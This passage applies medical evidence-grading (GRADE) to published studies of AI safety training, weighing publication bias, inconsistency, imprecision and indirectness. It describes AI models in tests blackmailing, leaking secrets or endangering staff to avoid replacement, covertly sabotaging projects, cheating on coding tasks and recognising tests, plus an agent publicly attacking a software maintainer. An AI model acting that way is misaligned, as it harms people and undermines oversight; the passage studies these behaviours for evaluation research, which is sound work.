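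The decision also shows a weakness in any record that covers only released models. If a developer holds back the models that fail its alignment tests, every released model will have passed, whether or not the developer's training methods have improved. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model even from internal use, so a model could fail long before the public hears of it. Anthropic may never have held back a model over blackmail, but if it had, its released models could still show the same unbroken run of perfect scores since Claude Haiku 4.5.

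### Registering experiments in advance

Medicine's main remedy is registration, in which researchers announce a trial before they know the result. Registration requirements took effect in 2005, and a 2007 US law required results to be reported. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) updated the antidepressant comparison with 30 trials of four newer drugs. Journals reported 7 of the 15 negative trials (47%) in line with the FDA's view, compared with about one in ten for the older drugs. Journals exaggerated the newer drugs' effects by 0.05 standard deviations, compared with 0.10 for the older drugs.

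The rules may not fully explain the improvement, because the newer trials were also about three times as large, which would make them harder to ignore. Some publication bias also remained. The FDA had two positive and five negative trials of vilazodone, one of the new drugs, and only the positive ones appeared in journals. Guyatt and colleagues also cite a study of 400 trials registered on ClinicalTrials.gov, in which 118 had no public results four years after completion.

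Registering one final experiment would be more practical than registering every training run, because AI developers make many small runs while exploring an idea. After choosing its dataset, the developer would tell an outside body which models it will train, how many times, and which tests and grader it will use. It would then publish the results whatever they were, along with the number of earlier exploratory runs.

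Advance registration would also show when each evaluation was built. Six days after publishing the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI revised it to clarify which alignment evaluations it had built after training and how its honeypot evaluation related to the training. Readers need that information to judge generalisation, and a dated registration would have provided it from the start.

Laws that apply to the largest models may not produce such a register. For example, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models under the EU AI Act and depends on legal thresholds for computing power. A duty based on a model's scale does not by itself oblige a company to list its failed attempts to fine-tune smaller models.

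### When to write "strongly suspected"

Reviewers need a rule that is stricter than waiting for proof but does not condemn every developer automatically. In the table below, the first row is Core GRADE's own rule and the others are proposed additions for safety fine-tuning:

| What reviewers know | Entry |
|---|---|
| A relevant experiment exists, its results are unavailable, and they could substantially change the answer | Strongly suspected |
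| The developer ran all the experiments, does not account for comparable ones it may have left out, and such results could change the answer | Strongly suspected |
| The developer registered the experiment in advance and reported it in full, or an outside auditor confirmed that it reported every comparable run | Undetected |
| Missing results are possible but could hardly change the answer to the claim under review | Undetected |

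Whether an unpublished result "could change the answer" depends on the claim, and the same report can support several. The narrow claim for *Teaching Claude Why* concerns one dataset, one model and one set of honeypots. Experiments on other models have no bearing on it, and reviewers have already rated the evidence down for the choice among datasets. Only unpublished repeats of the same training could change the answer, and the published results make a reversal unlikely. For example, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model without revising the questions, which was nearly a repeat, and it scored almost as well. Publication bias is therefore rated as undetected for the narrow claim.

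The middle claim covers other Claude models of similar size and situations unlike both the training and the honeypots. An unpublished failure on a second model or a different test would matter a great deal to this claim, and outsiders cannot tell whether there was one. Kutasov and colleagues publish several failures, including the weak effect of plain honeypot refusals and the poor results from selecting transcripts with the preference model, but these are failures of alternative methods and make the difficult advice method look better. The entry for publication bias should be "strongly suspected", which lowers the certainty rating by one level.

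That deduction also helps decide whether the middle claim should lose one level or two for risk of bias, which is a close call. In his answers to readers, Guyatt advises reviewers to check that the final rating matches their overall judgment of the evidence, and to adjust a borderline deduction if it does not. One level for each problem is enough here, because a second level for risk of bias would rest mainly on an untested suspicion about the grader.

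Publication bias is also strongly suspected for the broad claim, partly because developers choose which models to release. Anthropic could regain the level lost on the middle claim by listing every model it trained on difficult advice, every test it ran on them and the results, and letting an outside auditor check the list against its training logs.

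## Inconsistency and imprecision when one developer ran the studies

Readers could have a full list of a developer's experiments and still not know whether training the models again would give the same results. GRADE covers this question under inconsistency (whether studies agree) and imprecision (whether there is enough data). Both depend on the number of independent observations, which is usually far smaller than the number of test runs when one developer ran the studies.

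### How Core GRADE judges disagreement

Reviewers following *Core GRADE 3* start with a forest plot, which shows each study's estimate and confidence interval on its own line. They check how far apart the estimates are and how much the intervals overlap. The paper illustrates this with two invented sets of four trials each. In the first set, the relative risks lie between 0.71 and 0.76 and the intervals mostly coincide. In the second, the treatment more than halves the risk in two trials and raises it by 17% and 25% in the other two, and the intervals of the two pairs do not overlap. The combined relative risk is almost the same for both sets (0.73 and 0.74), so a reader who saw only the average would miss the conflict.

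Disagreement between studies matters less if their estimates fall on the same side of the chosen threshold. Thirteen trials tested injections of local painkiller around the knee after replacement surgery, and their estimates differed widely. Twelve of them favoured the injections, so reviewers who ask only whether there is any effect have no reason to rate down for inconsistency. If the reviewers instead set the threshold at a minimal important difference of 10 points on a 100-point pain scale, five trials fall short and eight reach it, so the reviewers should rate down.

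Many reviews also report I², the percentage of the variation between studies that chance does not explain. It was 95% for the knee trials, although the disagreement did not matter for one of the two questions. Murad, Wang and Falck-Ytter (2024), in *Facilitating GRADE judgements about the inconsistency of effects*, warn that I² also tends to be too low when there are fewer than ten studies. They prefer to add up the statistical weight of the studies that support each conclusion. In a review of home ventilation for chronic lung disease, I² was only 27%, but studies with just half the weight supported a small reduction in deaths. The rest were divided between a moderate reduction, a trivial effect and a small increase. They think rating down is justified in that case.

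Before rating down, reviewers try to explain the disagreement by dividing the studies into subgroups. They should test few hypotheses, ideally no more than three, and predict in advance which group will benefit more. Comparing subgroups within one study is more convincing than comparing different studies, which may differ in many other ways. For example, trials of beta blockers for heart failure found fewer deaths where the drugs slowed the heart more. Chance was an unlikely explanation, but the reviewers had compared different trials and tested 12 hypotheses, so *Core GRADE 3* gives the finding only moderate credibility, which is still enough for reviewers to rate each subgroup separately.

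### The single-study rule

Core GRADE users do not rate down for inconsistency if only one eligible study exists. This makes some sense in medicine, because there are no other results to compare the study with, and reviewers can still rate down for imprecision if it is small.

The rule works badly for training methods, as a recent pair of studies shows. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter language models on text with added machine-written documents about AI. Adding documents about well-behaved AI lowered the models' misalignment scores from 45% to 9%, and adding documents about misbehaving AI raised them. Later training weakened these effects but did not remove them. A reviewer who had only this study would deduct nothing for inconsistency.

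OpenAI then tried the same kind of documents on a different model and found no benefit in tests where the model works as an agent. Because the two studies conflict, the reviewer may have to lower the rating by one level for inconsistency, even though there is now more evidence about the method. In this domain, repeating an experiment can only lower the rating, so a claim that nobody has checked is the least likely to be marked down.

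### OpenAI's study of documents about AI

OpenAI's March 2026 study resembles Anthropic's experiments with synthetic documents. OpenAI took a model the size of o4-mini, one of its smaller reasoning models, after ordinary pretraining. It trained one copy on about 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents, or 340 million tokens. In these news articles, textbook chapters, film plots and other texts, an AI faces a choice, acts well and avoids the alternative for stated reasons. OpenAI trained a second copy on the same number of documents in which the AI acts badly, and gave a third copy neither set. Training between pretraining and fine-tuning is called midtraining.

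All three copies then went through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning. OpenAI left out safety training so that it would not obscure the effect of the documents.

The effect depended on how close the test was to the documents:

| Type of test | Result |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions used to generate the documents | Good documents did best and bad documents worst |
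| Multiple-choice questions based on an AI safety textbook | The same order, with smaller gaps |
| Seven chat tests | Good and bad documents gave similar scores on five of the seven |
| Agentic tests, such as secretly breaking rules or cheating on impossible coding tasks | No significant difference between the three copies on average |

In the two remaining chat tests, the copy with good documents behaved better in a version of Anthropic's blackmail scenario, while the copy with bad documents behaved better on a test of concern for human well-being.

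Both copies with documents scored at least as well as the copy without them on every chat test, which makes it harder to credit the good examples for any improvement. OpenAI suggests that reading about AI misbehaviour may have made the subject more prominent to the model, regardless of how the AI in the text behaved. It also says the documents may have made the model better at recognising tests.

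Both explanations are hard to exclude in the document experiments of Kutasov and colleagues, because the main comparison models had only chat training. Adding a model trained on the same number of documents about badly behaved AI would show how much of the improvement came from the good behaviour in the text.

### OpenAI's study of beneficial traits

A second OpenAI study had more encouraging results. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (June 2026) used reinforcement learning to reward a model for traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction.

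The researchers wrote conversations to test 15 traits in 12 domains, including health, law and engineering. These made up 5% of the reinforcement learning data, and the other 95% was ordinary material. The comparison model started from the same point and was trained with the same amount of computing, but only on ordinary material. This controls for extra training better than a comparison with an untouched model does.

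The researchers then ran both models on 53 evaluations built independently of the trait data, some public and some internal to OpenAI. The trained model did better on 44 of them (83%), and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. After a correction for multiple comparisons, 30 improvements and 3 declines were statistically significant.

Jagadeesh and colleagues also trained three other models to find out what caused the improvement:

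- One had trait conversations only about health. It did better on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health. On coding tasks that a model can pass only by cheating, its score for avoiding cheating rose from 13.6% to 40.0%.
- Another had no trait conversations about health or science, but still improved on health evaluations.
- A third had the same conversations as the main model, but the reward was for general helpfulness. It showed no significant improvement on any of ten evaluations, whereas the main model improved significantly on seven of them.

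The third result suggests the reward caused the difference, since the conversations were the same. Refusals explain only part of the improvement. The trained model refused more often on the alignment evaluations (23.9%, compared with 13.2%), but it still scored higher on 19 of 20 evaluations when the researchers counted only questions that both models answered.

The study by Jagadeesh and colleagues is strong evidence that some safety training generalises, although OpenAI owned the method, the model and many of the tests. It is much weaker evidence about Anthropic's methods, because the researchers did no synthetic document fine-tuning beforehand and rewarded good answers without separately teaching the model the reasons behind them.

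### Model spec midtraining on open models

The study closest to Anthropic's document experiments, *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), came out three days before *Teaching Claude Why*. It trained models on documents that discuss a model spec, a text that describes how a model should behave, and then fine-tuned them on example conversations that follow the spec.

The first experiment, a toy example, showed how documents can change what a model learns from later training. Two copies of Llama 3.1-8B, a model whose weights anyone can download, were fine-tuned on the same cheese preferences. One had earlier been trained on documents that attributed these preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that attributed them to a liking for American things. The model trained on the affordability documents then preferred affordable art and transport,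 while the other took more pro-American positions on politics. The conversations about cheese fitted both explanations, and the documents determined which one each model learned.

For the safety experiment, the researchers wrote a spec that explains why an AI should not fight its own replacement. The test put the model in charge of a company's email, where it discovers that it may be replaced and could leak secrets or endanger an employee to prevent this. The training conversations were single exchanges with no tools:

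| Open model | Misbehaviour before | Conversations with written reasoning, no documents | Documents, then conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

Training on documents alone or conversations alone worked much less well than combining them. But Qwen3-32B approached zero misbehaviour without any documents when it was trained on enough conversations that included written reasoning, so documents may add little after heavy training on such conversations.

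The researchers also tested whether giving reasons for rules matters. They took a spec of five rules and either explained the values behind each rule or added more detailed subrules, keeping the two versions equally long. Both versions did better than the bare rules. Models trained on the bare rules sometimes reinterpreted their safety policies to justify harm. In Qwen2.5-32B, the rate fell from 20% to 12% with subrules and to 2% with explanations.

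The open models come from other companies, so the result does not depend on anything peculiar to Claude. But the two lead researchers were on Anthropic's fellowship programme, and Kutasov was one of their advisers. They also tested the models on scenarios from the same family as Anthropic's honeypots. The study therefore repeats part of the work on new models, but it is not independent of Anthropic.

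### Same intervention or different subgroups?

Reviewers can only look for inconsistency among studies that address the same question. None of these studies used anything like the difficult advice dataset by itself:

| Study | Training | Match with Anthropic's methods |
|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues | Documents about AI behaviour during pretraining | Similar format, but scenarios instead of a constitution |
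| OpenAI (March 2026) | The same kind of documents, then reasoning training | Similar format, but no constitution and no safety training |
| Jagadeesh and colleagues | Reinforcement learning that rewards beneficial traits | Different method with the same aim |
| Li, Wichers and colleagues | Documents about a spec, then conversations that follow it | Close to the constitutional documents followed by good examples |

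The narrow and middle claims cover only Claude models, so only Anthropic's study is eligible for them. The two document studies from outside Anthropic are relevant to the broad claim because their documents explained why the AI acted as it did.

The evidence for the broad claim therefore conflicts. Documents followed by further training greatly reduced misbehaviour in Anthropic's honeypots and in the Qwen models, but made no clear difference in OpenAI's agentic tests. Could a subgroup explain the conflict?

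The quantity of documents is a poor explanation. OpenAI wondered whether 340 million tokens was too few, but Anthropic's largest collections were about the same size, and Li, Wichers and colleagues used only 41 million.

Later safety training is a more promising explanation, because OpenAI left it out. The Qwen experiments support this explanation. Within one study, documents worked far better when conversations about good behaviour followed them. However, Anthropic's documents lowered blackmail considerably even when only generic chat data followed. OpenAI had also not predicted a direction, saying that safety training might either strengthen the effect or interfere with it.

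A third possibility is that the benefit shrinks as the test becomes less like the training. OpenAI's results fit this pattern within a single study, as do those of Anthropic's models trained on synthetic honeypots, which improved on the honeypots but not on the broader assessment. In the blackmail test, which both companies used, good documents helped in both cases. Yet training on difficult advice and training on health conversations both improved behaviour in situations quite unlike the training, so this difference alone does not explain the results.

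None of these explanations is credible enough to justify dividing the broad claim into subgroups. The disagreement remains unexplained, so reviewers should rate down for it. Distance is still a good reason to rate the narrow and middle claims separately.

### Follow-up work since May 2026

Later papers have borrowed parts of Anthropic's approach, but the three below do not repeat its main comparison.

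*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), from November, comes closest in method. It trains models on documents about a constitution, generated by a pipeline adapted from Li, Wichers and colleagues. It then follows Kutasov and colleagues in collecting answers from a model with the constitution in its instructions, here OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, and deleting those instructions before training. However, it studies what happens when reinforcement learning rewards such models for misbehaving, which is a different question. Claude models wrote the documents and judged answers during reinforcement learning, so even a study outside Anthropic can depend on Anthropic's models.

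*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that synthetic document fine-tuning does not protect a model from the wider misbehaviour that can follow when it learns to cheat for rewards. Anthropic never claimed such protection, so this finding does not contradict its claims.

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) describes the evidence on how well midtraining survives later training as mixed. One study it reviews found that constitutional documents helped in several settings, but helped less when the model had to resist active pressure. Another found that the results were sensitive to the details of training.

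Outsiders cannot repeat the experiment exactly, because Anthropic does not release the weights of Sonnet 4. They could try difficult advice on an open model, since Kutasov and colleagues describe how they made the data. A failure on an open model would be very informative about the broad claim, though it would not refute the narrow one.

### A proposed change to the single-study rule

The following rule is a proposal, not part of GRADE. Reviewers should first ask which models the claim covers. If it covers only the model the developer trained, they should follow Core GRADE and not rate down for inconsistency when there is only one study. If it covers other models and nobody has repeated the comparison on any of them, they should record consistency as "untested" and rate down one level.

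| Evidence for a claim that covers other models | Core GRADE | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| One study, no repeat | No deduction | One level |
| Repeats on other models agree | No deduction | No deduction |
| Repeats disagree, with no credible explanation | One level | One level |

With this change, a repeat study can raise the rating for inconsistency but can no longer lower it. Anthropic could do the repeat itself, by training a second Claude model, if the claim is about Claude models, but another developer has to try the method if the claim is about any developer's models.

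One objection is that a single large drug trial does not lose a level this way. That leniency is reasonable in medicine because relative effects seldom differ much between groups of patients, whereas results already differ a good deal across the studies of training methods above.

A more serious objection is that an untested claim should be marked down less than one with known conflicting results. That is true, but a four-level scale has no room for a smaller deduction. Making no deduction would treat untested claims the same as confirmed ones, which seems worse.

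The deduction is separate from the penalty for publication bias, although the two look similar. It addresses experiments that may never have been run, rather than results that may exist but remain hidden. An auditor could confirm that Anthropic hid nothing and still find that it had tried the method on only one model.

### Confidence intervals and large effects

Guyatt and colleagues also advise reviewers to check for suspiciously large effects, even when the confidence interval stays clear of the threshold. Large effects are rare in randomised trials, and attempts to repeat early studies that found them often fail. If a treatment appears to reduce risk by more than 40%, or possibly 30%, reviewers should consider rating down unless the studies are big enough.

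A sample is big enough if it reaches the optimal information size, which is the number of participants a single well-planned trial would need. Reviewers usually calculate this number for a modest relative reduction of 20 or 25%, with a 5% chance of a false positive and a 20% chance of missing a real effect.

Nearly every headline result in this field is large enough to trigger the check. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 has a misbehaviour rate of 22%. To detect a 25% relative reduction, to 16.5%, a trial would need about 800 observations in each group, or 1,600 in all. A developer can collect that many test runs in an afternoon, but they may not count as 1,600 separate observations.

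### What counts as one observation

For a claim about a training method, the unit of analysis is the training run rather than the prompt. Reviewers should count scenarios as well as training runs, because running one blackmail scenario 1,000 times gives a precise estimate for that scenario but little evidence of how the model would behave in a different one.

Published error bars often leave out variation between training runs. Jagadeesh and colleagues calculated theirs over samples, so the bars show how much a score might change if the researchers drew new samples from the same trained model. Li, Wichers and colleagues trained each of their main models four times and based the error bars on those four runs, which is much more useful. If all four models with documents scored better than all four without, the probability of that happening by chance would be 1 in 70. With one model of each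 kind, it would be 1 in 2, however many prompts the researchers used.

GRADE already has a way to calculate the optimal information size for outcomes measured on a scale, and it can be adapted to training runs. Each run produces one misbehaviour rate. The number of runs needed depends on the smallest difference worth detecting and on how much the rate varies from run to run. For a difference of 5.5 percentage points, the same as above, the usual formula gives:

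runs per group ≈ 15.7 × (standard deviation between runs)² ÷ 5.5²

| Standard deviation between runs | Runs needed per group |
|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 1 |
| 3 points | 5 |
| 5 points | 13 |
| 10 points | 52 |

The formula is only approximate for such small numbers, and a developer needs at least two runs to estimate the standard deviation. Still, the table shows that a method with stable results does not need dozens of expensive training runs, though the developer has to show that the results are stable. Using training runs as the unit is a proposal and not part of GRADE.

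### Zero events in n runs

Kutasov and colleagues report perfect blackmail scores for Claude models since Haiku 4.5. A perfect score is a count of zero instances of blackmail, and the uncertainty of that count is easy to calculate.

If the true rate of blackmail is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. For all but very small *n*, it is close to 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three:

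| Independent runs with no event | Upper limit on the true rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 15% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 300,000 | 0.001%, or 10 per million |

Lynch and colleagues ran their sabotage scenario 20 times per model, and ten of the models never sabotaged the project covertly. For each of those models, the true rate could be as high as 15%. Combining all 200 runs would lower that limit to 1.5%, but it would treat the ten models as interchangeable. They may not be, since Gemini 3.1 Pro sabotaged the same project in 11 of 20 runs.

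The rule also assumes that the runs are independent, and runs of the same scenario are not. A model that resists blackmail once will probably resist it when only the names change. Anthropic has described its suite as many variants of three scenarios. In an invented example, a model completes 1,000 runs without misbehaving, divided equally among three scenarios. The design effect tells us how many independent runs this is worth:

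design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

Here *m* is the number of runs per scenario and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same scenario. With *m* = 333 and a modest ρ of 0.1, the design effect is about 34. The 1,000 runs then provide as much information as about 29 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 0.3% to about 10%. If ρ were 1, there would be only three independent observations, and the upper limit, calculated exactly, would be 63%.

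These limits apply to the whole class of scenarios that the developer's three came from. For those three scenarios alone, the limit of 0.3% is correct. A result of zero on the blackmail suite is therefore good evidence about that suite but weak evidence about similar situations outside it.

### From 53 benchmarks to fewer than five

Applying the same formula changes how strong the evidence from 44 improvements out of 53 is. If the trait training had no effect, each benchmark score would be about as likely to go up as down, like a coin toss. A sign test puts the probability of 53 tosses splitting at least as unevenly as 44 to 9 at about 1 in 800,000.

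Coin tosses are independent, whereas all 53 benchmarks tested the same two trained models. If the trained model happened to come out unusually honest, it would do better on many benchmarks together. With a correlation of 0.2 between benchmarks, the calculation is:

1 + (53 − 1) × 0.2 = 11.4

53 ÷ 11.4 ≈ 4.6 independent benchmarks

Adjusted for a correlation of 0.2 between benchmarks and rounded to whole numbers, the result resembles four improvements out of five. Coin tosses would give a split at least this uneven, in either direction, about 38% of the time. Even five out of five would not pass the usual 5% standard. More benchmarks would hardly help, because at this correlation the effective number of independent benchmarks can never exceed 1 ÷ 0.2, or five.

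Everything depends on the correlation:

| Correlation between benchmarks | Effective number | Roughly equivalent to | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53 | 44 of 53 | 0.000001 |
| 0.107 | 8.1 | 7 of 8 | 0.07 |
| 0.2 | 4.6 | 4 of 5 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 of 2 | 0.50 |

Jagadeesh and colleagues measured an average correlation of 0.107 between 33 alignment evaluations across 13 OpenAI models. They present it as evidence that alignment is partly a single underlying property, so training a few traits might improve many behaviours. But the more alignment is a single property, the less independent the 53 results are, and the fewer separate confirmations they provide. The figure is also only a rough guide, because it compares scores across models that differ in many ways. The relevant correlation is between the changes in benchmark scores when someone repeats the same training, and measuring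 it would take several runs.

A sign test also ignores how large the improvements were. Many were too large for sampling error to explain, but they could still be due to luck in the training run. The additional models are better evidence on this. Three models with rewards for beneficial traits improved, while the model with rewards for general helpfulness performed much like the comparison model. If the rewards made no difference, these three would be the best of the five models about one time in ten. This calculation is crude because the researchers did not run every model on every evaluation, but it is a fairer summary of the evidence than one in 800,000. Two or three more training runs would improve the evidence more than another hundred benchmarks.

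### Applying both domains to the main case

Inconsistency does not lower the rating for the narrow claim that difficult advice reduces misbehaviour in the honeypots, because that claim covers only the model Anthropic trained. Imprecision is harder to judge, because the relative reduction is over 90%, far beyond the point where Guyatt and colleagues become suspicious. Kutasov and colleagues also do not say in their text how many times they trained each model.

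The near-repeat with unrevised questions gives two rates to compare, 2% and about 1%, which suggest a standard deviation between runs of under one percentage point. This estimate is rough, because it rests on only two models and rates near zero have little room to vary. But the standard deviation would have to exceed ten points before luck could plausibly explain a fall from 22% to 1%. The narrow claim should therefore not be rated down for imprecision, provided that it only says misbehaviour falls. A claim that difficult advice works better than the best honeypot data should be rated down, because luck could plausibly explain the difference between 1% and 3%.

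For the middle claim, Anthropic reports the broader assessment for Sonnet 4 with difficult advice, but does not report repeating that comparison on a second model. In its experiment with four versions of a Haiku-class model, the version without constitutional documents did worst, but it would have come last one time in four even if the documents had no effect. Consistency is untested and the results are imprecise because there are very few independent training runs, so reviewers should take off one level for the two problems together.

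| Claim | Inconsistency | Imprecision | Levels lost for both | Rating so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Not applicable to a single model | Not serious for the direction of the effect | 0 | Moderate |
| Middle | Untested | Few training runs | 1 | Very low |
| Broad | Unexplained disagreement between developers | Few training runs | 1 | Very low |

The ratings include the earlier deductions for risk of bias and publication bias. Anthropic could recover the level the middle claim loses here by training a second Claude model on the difficult advice dataset, repeating the training a few times on each model, and reporting every run's results on the broader assessment. The dataset has only 3 million tokens, so this would be a small expense for a company that trains frontier models.

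## Indirectness between test scenarios and behaviour in use

In GRADE, indirectness covers the gap between the question that researchers studied and the question that a decision-maker has. Anthropic's results are about behaviour in honeypots, but hospitals and banks that use a model want to know how it will behave in their own work. More training runs would make the honeypot results more precise but would not make them more direct.

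### Indirectness and inconsistency

Whether a problem counts as inconsistency or indirectness depends on what data exist. If researchers have tested a treatment in both older and younger people, reviewers can compare the two groups and treat any disagreement as inconsistency. If nearly all the participants were young and the decision concerns older people, the problem is indirectness, and reviewers have to reason from biology or from similar diseases about whether the effect would differ. Guyatt and colleagues call this reasoning less secure than a direct comparison.

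Both situations occur in safety training. Several developers have trained models on documents about AI behaviour and got different results, so reviewers can examine the disagreement directly. For difficult advice, Anthropic has published results only for Claude Sonnet 4, so reviewers can only judge whether another model would respond the same way. The middle claim lost a level because nobody had repeated the comparison on a second model. By this definition, that deduction could equally count as indirectness, and reviewers should make it only once, in whichever domain they prefer.

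Systematic reviewers can often avoid indirectness by including only studies that fit their question, but guideline panels cannot, because patients and doctors need answers even when no one has run the right trial. A regulator who has to decide about a new model is in the same position as the panel.

Guyatt and colleagues estimate how likely reviewers are to rate down for each part of the question:

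| Part of the question | Likelihood of rating down in medicine | Typical mismatch in safety training |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Low | Larger models, later generations, other developers' models |
| Intervention | Intermediate | A recipe that the developer changes or does not fully describe |
| Comparison | Substantial, if an effective treatment already exists | A comparison model with weak safety training |
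| Outcome | High for surrogates | A honeypot rate in place of harm in use |

### Population: later models and other developers

In 2020 and 2021, randomised trials showed that two antibody treatments, sotrovimab and a combination of casirivimab and imdevimab, reduced deaths from covid-19. The World Health Organization recommended both. The antibodies work by binding to the virus's spike protein, which changed when the omicron variants took over. The guideline panel had no trials from the omicron period, but laboratory tests showed that the antibodies neutralised the new variants much less well. The original trials were sound, but their patients had been infected with earlier variants, so the panel decided that the trials had become very indirect evidence and strongly recommended against both treatments.

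Safety training that works on one model may not work on later models if they misbehave for a different reason. Kutasov and colleagues trace the blackmail to a gap in safety training, but a later model might misbehave because reinforcement learning rewarded it for cheating. They also accept that the methods could work less well as models become more capable, though they have seen no sign of this yet.

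Other developers' models differ in more ways, including their pretraining text and the character the developer wants the model to have. The controlled experiments also mostly used small and mid-sized models, so their results are less direct evidence about larger ones.

### Intervention: a recipe that changes

The US Food and Drug Administration approved the first continuous glucose monitors, which track blood sugar in people with diabetes, in the late 1990s. Early sensors lasted a few days. Later ones last weeks or months, and some systems control an insulin pump directly. Writers of guidelines on diabetes technology have had to choose between excluding trials of obsolete devices and including them but rating their evidence as less certain.

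Anthropic's training recipe is also becoming outdated. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4 to draft the difficult advice data because the more capable Opus 4 was more prone to the behaviour they wanted to remove. They expect that newer models could merge several of the steps. Anthropic's later models were also trained with documents about the constitution, new reinforcement learning tasks and other improvements, so customers never use a model that received only the difficult advice training. The example conversations in these experiments did not use extended thinking, in which a model reasons at length before it answers, so the results may not carry over to training that includes it.

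Poor descriptions of an intervention also make evidence indirect. Trials of cardiac rehabilitation described their programmes so vaguely that, according to surveys, hospitals ran programmes that differed substantially from the ones that had worked in the trials. Anthropic describes its data pipeline better, although the researchers warn that undocumented details may matter.

### Comparison: a weak or outdated baseline

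A review of 49 American trials in multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, found that seven began enrolling patients into a control group after an earlier trial had shown that another treatment was better. Drug companies were the main funders of all seven. In eight trials of newer antipsychotics, the comparison group received 20 mg of haloperidol a day, well above the recommended dose, which made the newer drugs' side effects look mild. Guyatt and colleagues would rate down for indirectness in such cases because the trials do not show how the new drug compares with the best available care.

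Sonnet 4's safety training had a gap that Anthropic has since filled, though the company did not choose the model to be a weak baseline. A developer adopting the method now would probably add difficult-advice examples to training that already includes tool-use examples, and would have less misbehaviour left to remove.

Reviewers faced a similar problem with burosumab, a drug for an inherited disorder of phosphate metabolism. They wanted to compare it with conventional treatment, but the only trial had used a placebo. They treated the trial's result as the largest advantage the drug could have over conventional treatment and rated the evidence down one level. The fall from 22% to about 1% is likewise best read as an upper limit on what difficult advice would add to a modern recipe in those honeypots.

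This matters less for the middle claim, which compares the method with other safety training. The models trained on synthetic honeypots received 10 to 28 times as many tokens as the model trained on difficult advice and still did worse on the broader assessment.

### Outcome: honeypot rates as a surrogate

Guyatt and colleagues most often consider a two-level deduction when studies measure surrogate outcomes. People with end-stage kidney disease have disturbed calcium and phosphate levels, which can lead to broken bones and heart attacks. Early studies of new treatments measured calcium and phosphate, which are so far from the outcomes patients care about that they warrant a two-level deduction. Bone density is a better guide to fractures, and calcium deposits in the coronary arteries are a better guide to heart attacks, so these may warrant only a one-level deduction. The size of the deduction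 depends on how likely a change in the surrogate is to be followed by a change in the outcome.

A honeypot rate is a distant surrogate for harm in use, more like calcium and phosphate levels than bone density as a surrogate for fractures. The harm a model does in use depends on how often it gets an opportunity to misbehave, how often it takes one and how much damage follows. Honeypots measure only how often the model takes an opportunity, in situations that a researcher invented.

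Lynch and colleagues describe a real incident in which a maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used software library, rejected a code contribution from an autonomous agent built with a tool called OpenClaw. The agent then published a personal attack on the maintainer to pressure him into reversing the decision. Nobody had threatened to replace the agent, and it had not found a secret to exploit, so a model could pass every blackmail honeypot and still behave this way.

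### Why medicine forgives differences between patients

Trial participants are often younger and healthier than the patients a doctor sees, but Core GRADE users seldom rate down the evidence for this, on the grounds that relative effects rarely depend on such characteristics. *GRADE equity guidelines 3* likewise states that relative effects are usually similar across populations and settings, and that false subgroup effects are common.

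The best evidence for this comes from Hanlon, Butterly and colleagues (2023), in *Treatment effect modification due to comorbidity*. They used individual records from 128,331 participants in 120 industry-sponsored trials, covering more than 20 conditions, to check whether treatments worked less well in people who also had other illnesses. They found no evidence of a difference for any condition. Some estimates were precise, such as the one for a class of diabetes drugs, where each extra illness changed the effect on blood sugar by 0.004 units (95% interval −0.01 to 0.02). Others were imprecise, such as the one for steroids in asthma (95% interval −1.07 to 0.54). The trials were not designed to answer this question, and few participants had more than three other illnesses.

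Medicine's record is also weaker than it looks. Kent, Rothwell and colleagues (2010) argue in *Assessing and reporting heterogeneity in treatment effects in clinical trials* that conventional subgroup analyses usually cannot detect even large variations in benefit. They are partly concerned with absolute benefit, which varies with baseline risk even when the relative effect is constant.

Researchers also often depart from their plans when they look for differences in treatment effects between patients. Gao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Effect Modification Analyses in Individual Participant Data Meta-Analyses*, examined 356 plans for pooling patient records from randomised trials. Almost all the plans included a check for such differences, but only 4% of those predicted the direction of the difference. Of 166 published reports, 19% contained exactly the checks in their plan.

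Some real differences have therefore probably gone unnoticed. But doctors have decades of trials in which large, common differences should have shown up, and they know that patients share most of their biology.

### Should safety training get the same leniency?

Safety training has no such record, and its relative effects already seem to vary widely. Training on synthetic honeypots nearly eliminated misbehaviour in Anthropic's own honeypots but did not reduce it on the broader assessment. Training on documents about well-behaved AI made no clear difference in OpenAI's agentic tests.

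Reviewers should therefore reverse medicine's default when they grade evidence about language models. Under this proposal, which is not part of GRADE, they would treat evidence as weaker when the models or situations studied differ from those in the target question, unless someone has shown that the effect is stable across differences of that kind. Developers could justify medicine's more lenient default with the kind of evidence medicine has, by repeating the same comparison across model sizes and generations and publishing the relative risk each time.

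This rule would be too harsh if reviewers deducted for every difference between the tests and actual use, because any claim that training generalises treats results from some situations as good enough evidence about others. OpenAI's study of beneficial traits, which used 53 evaluations, would be rated down as much as a study with one honeypot. The size of the deduction has to depend on how wide a range of situations the tests cover.

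Indirectness concerns only the distance from the test to the situations in the claim. The greater that distance, the less informative a result is about those situations. The distance from the training to the test also matters, because a good result is stronger evidence of generalisation when the test is further from the training. A good result after training on difficult advice is therefore stronger evidence than one after training on synthetic honeypots. Although this second distance is not part of indirectness, an effect that has already survived several large changes of situation is more likely to survive another.

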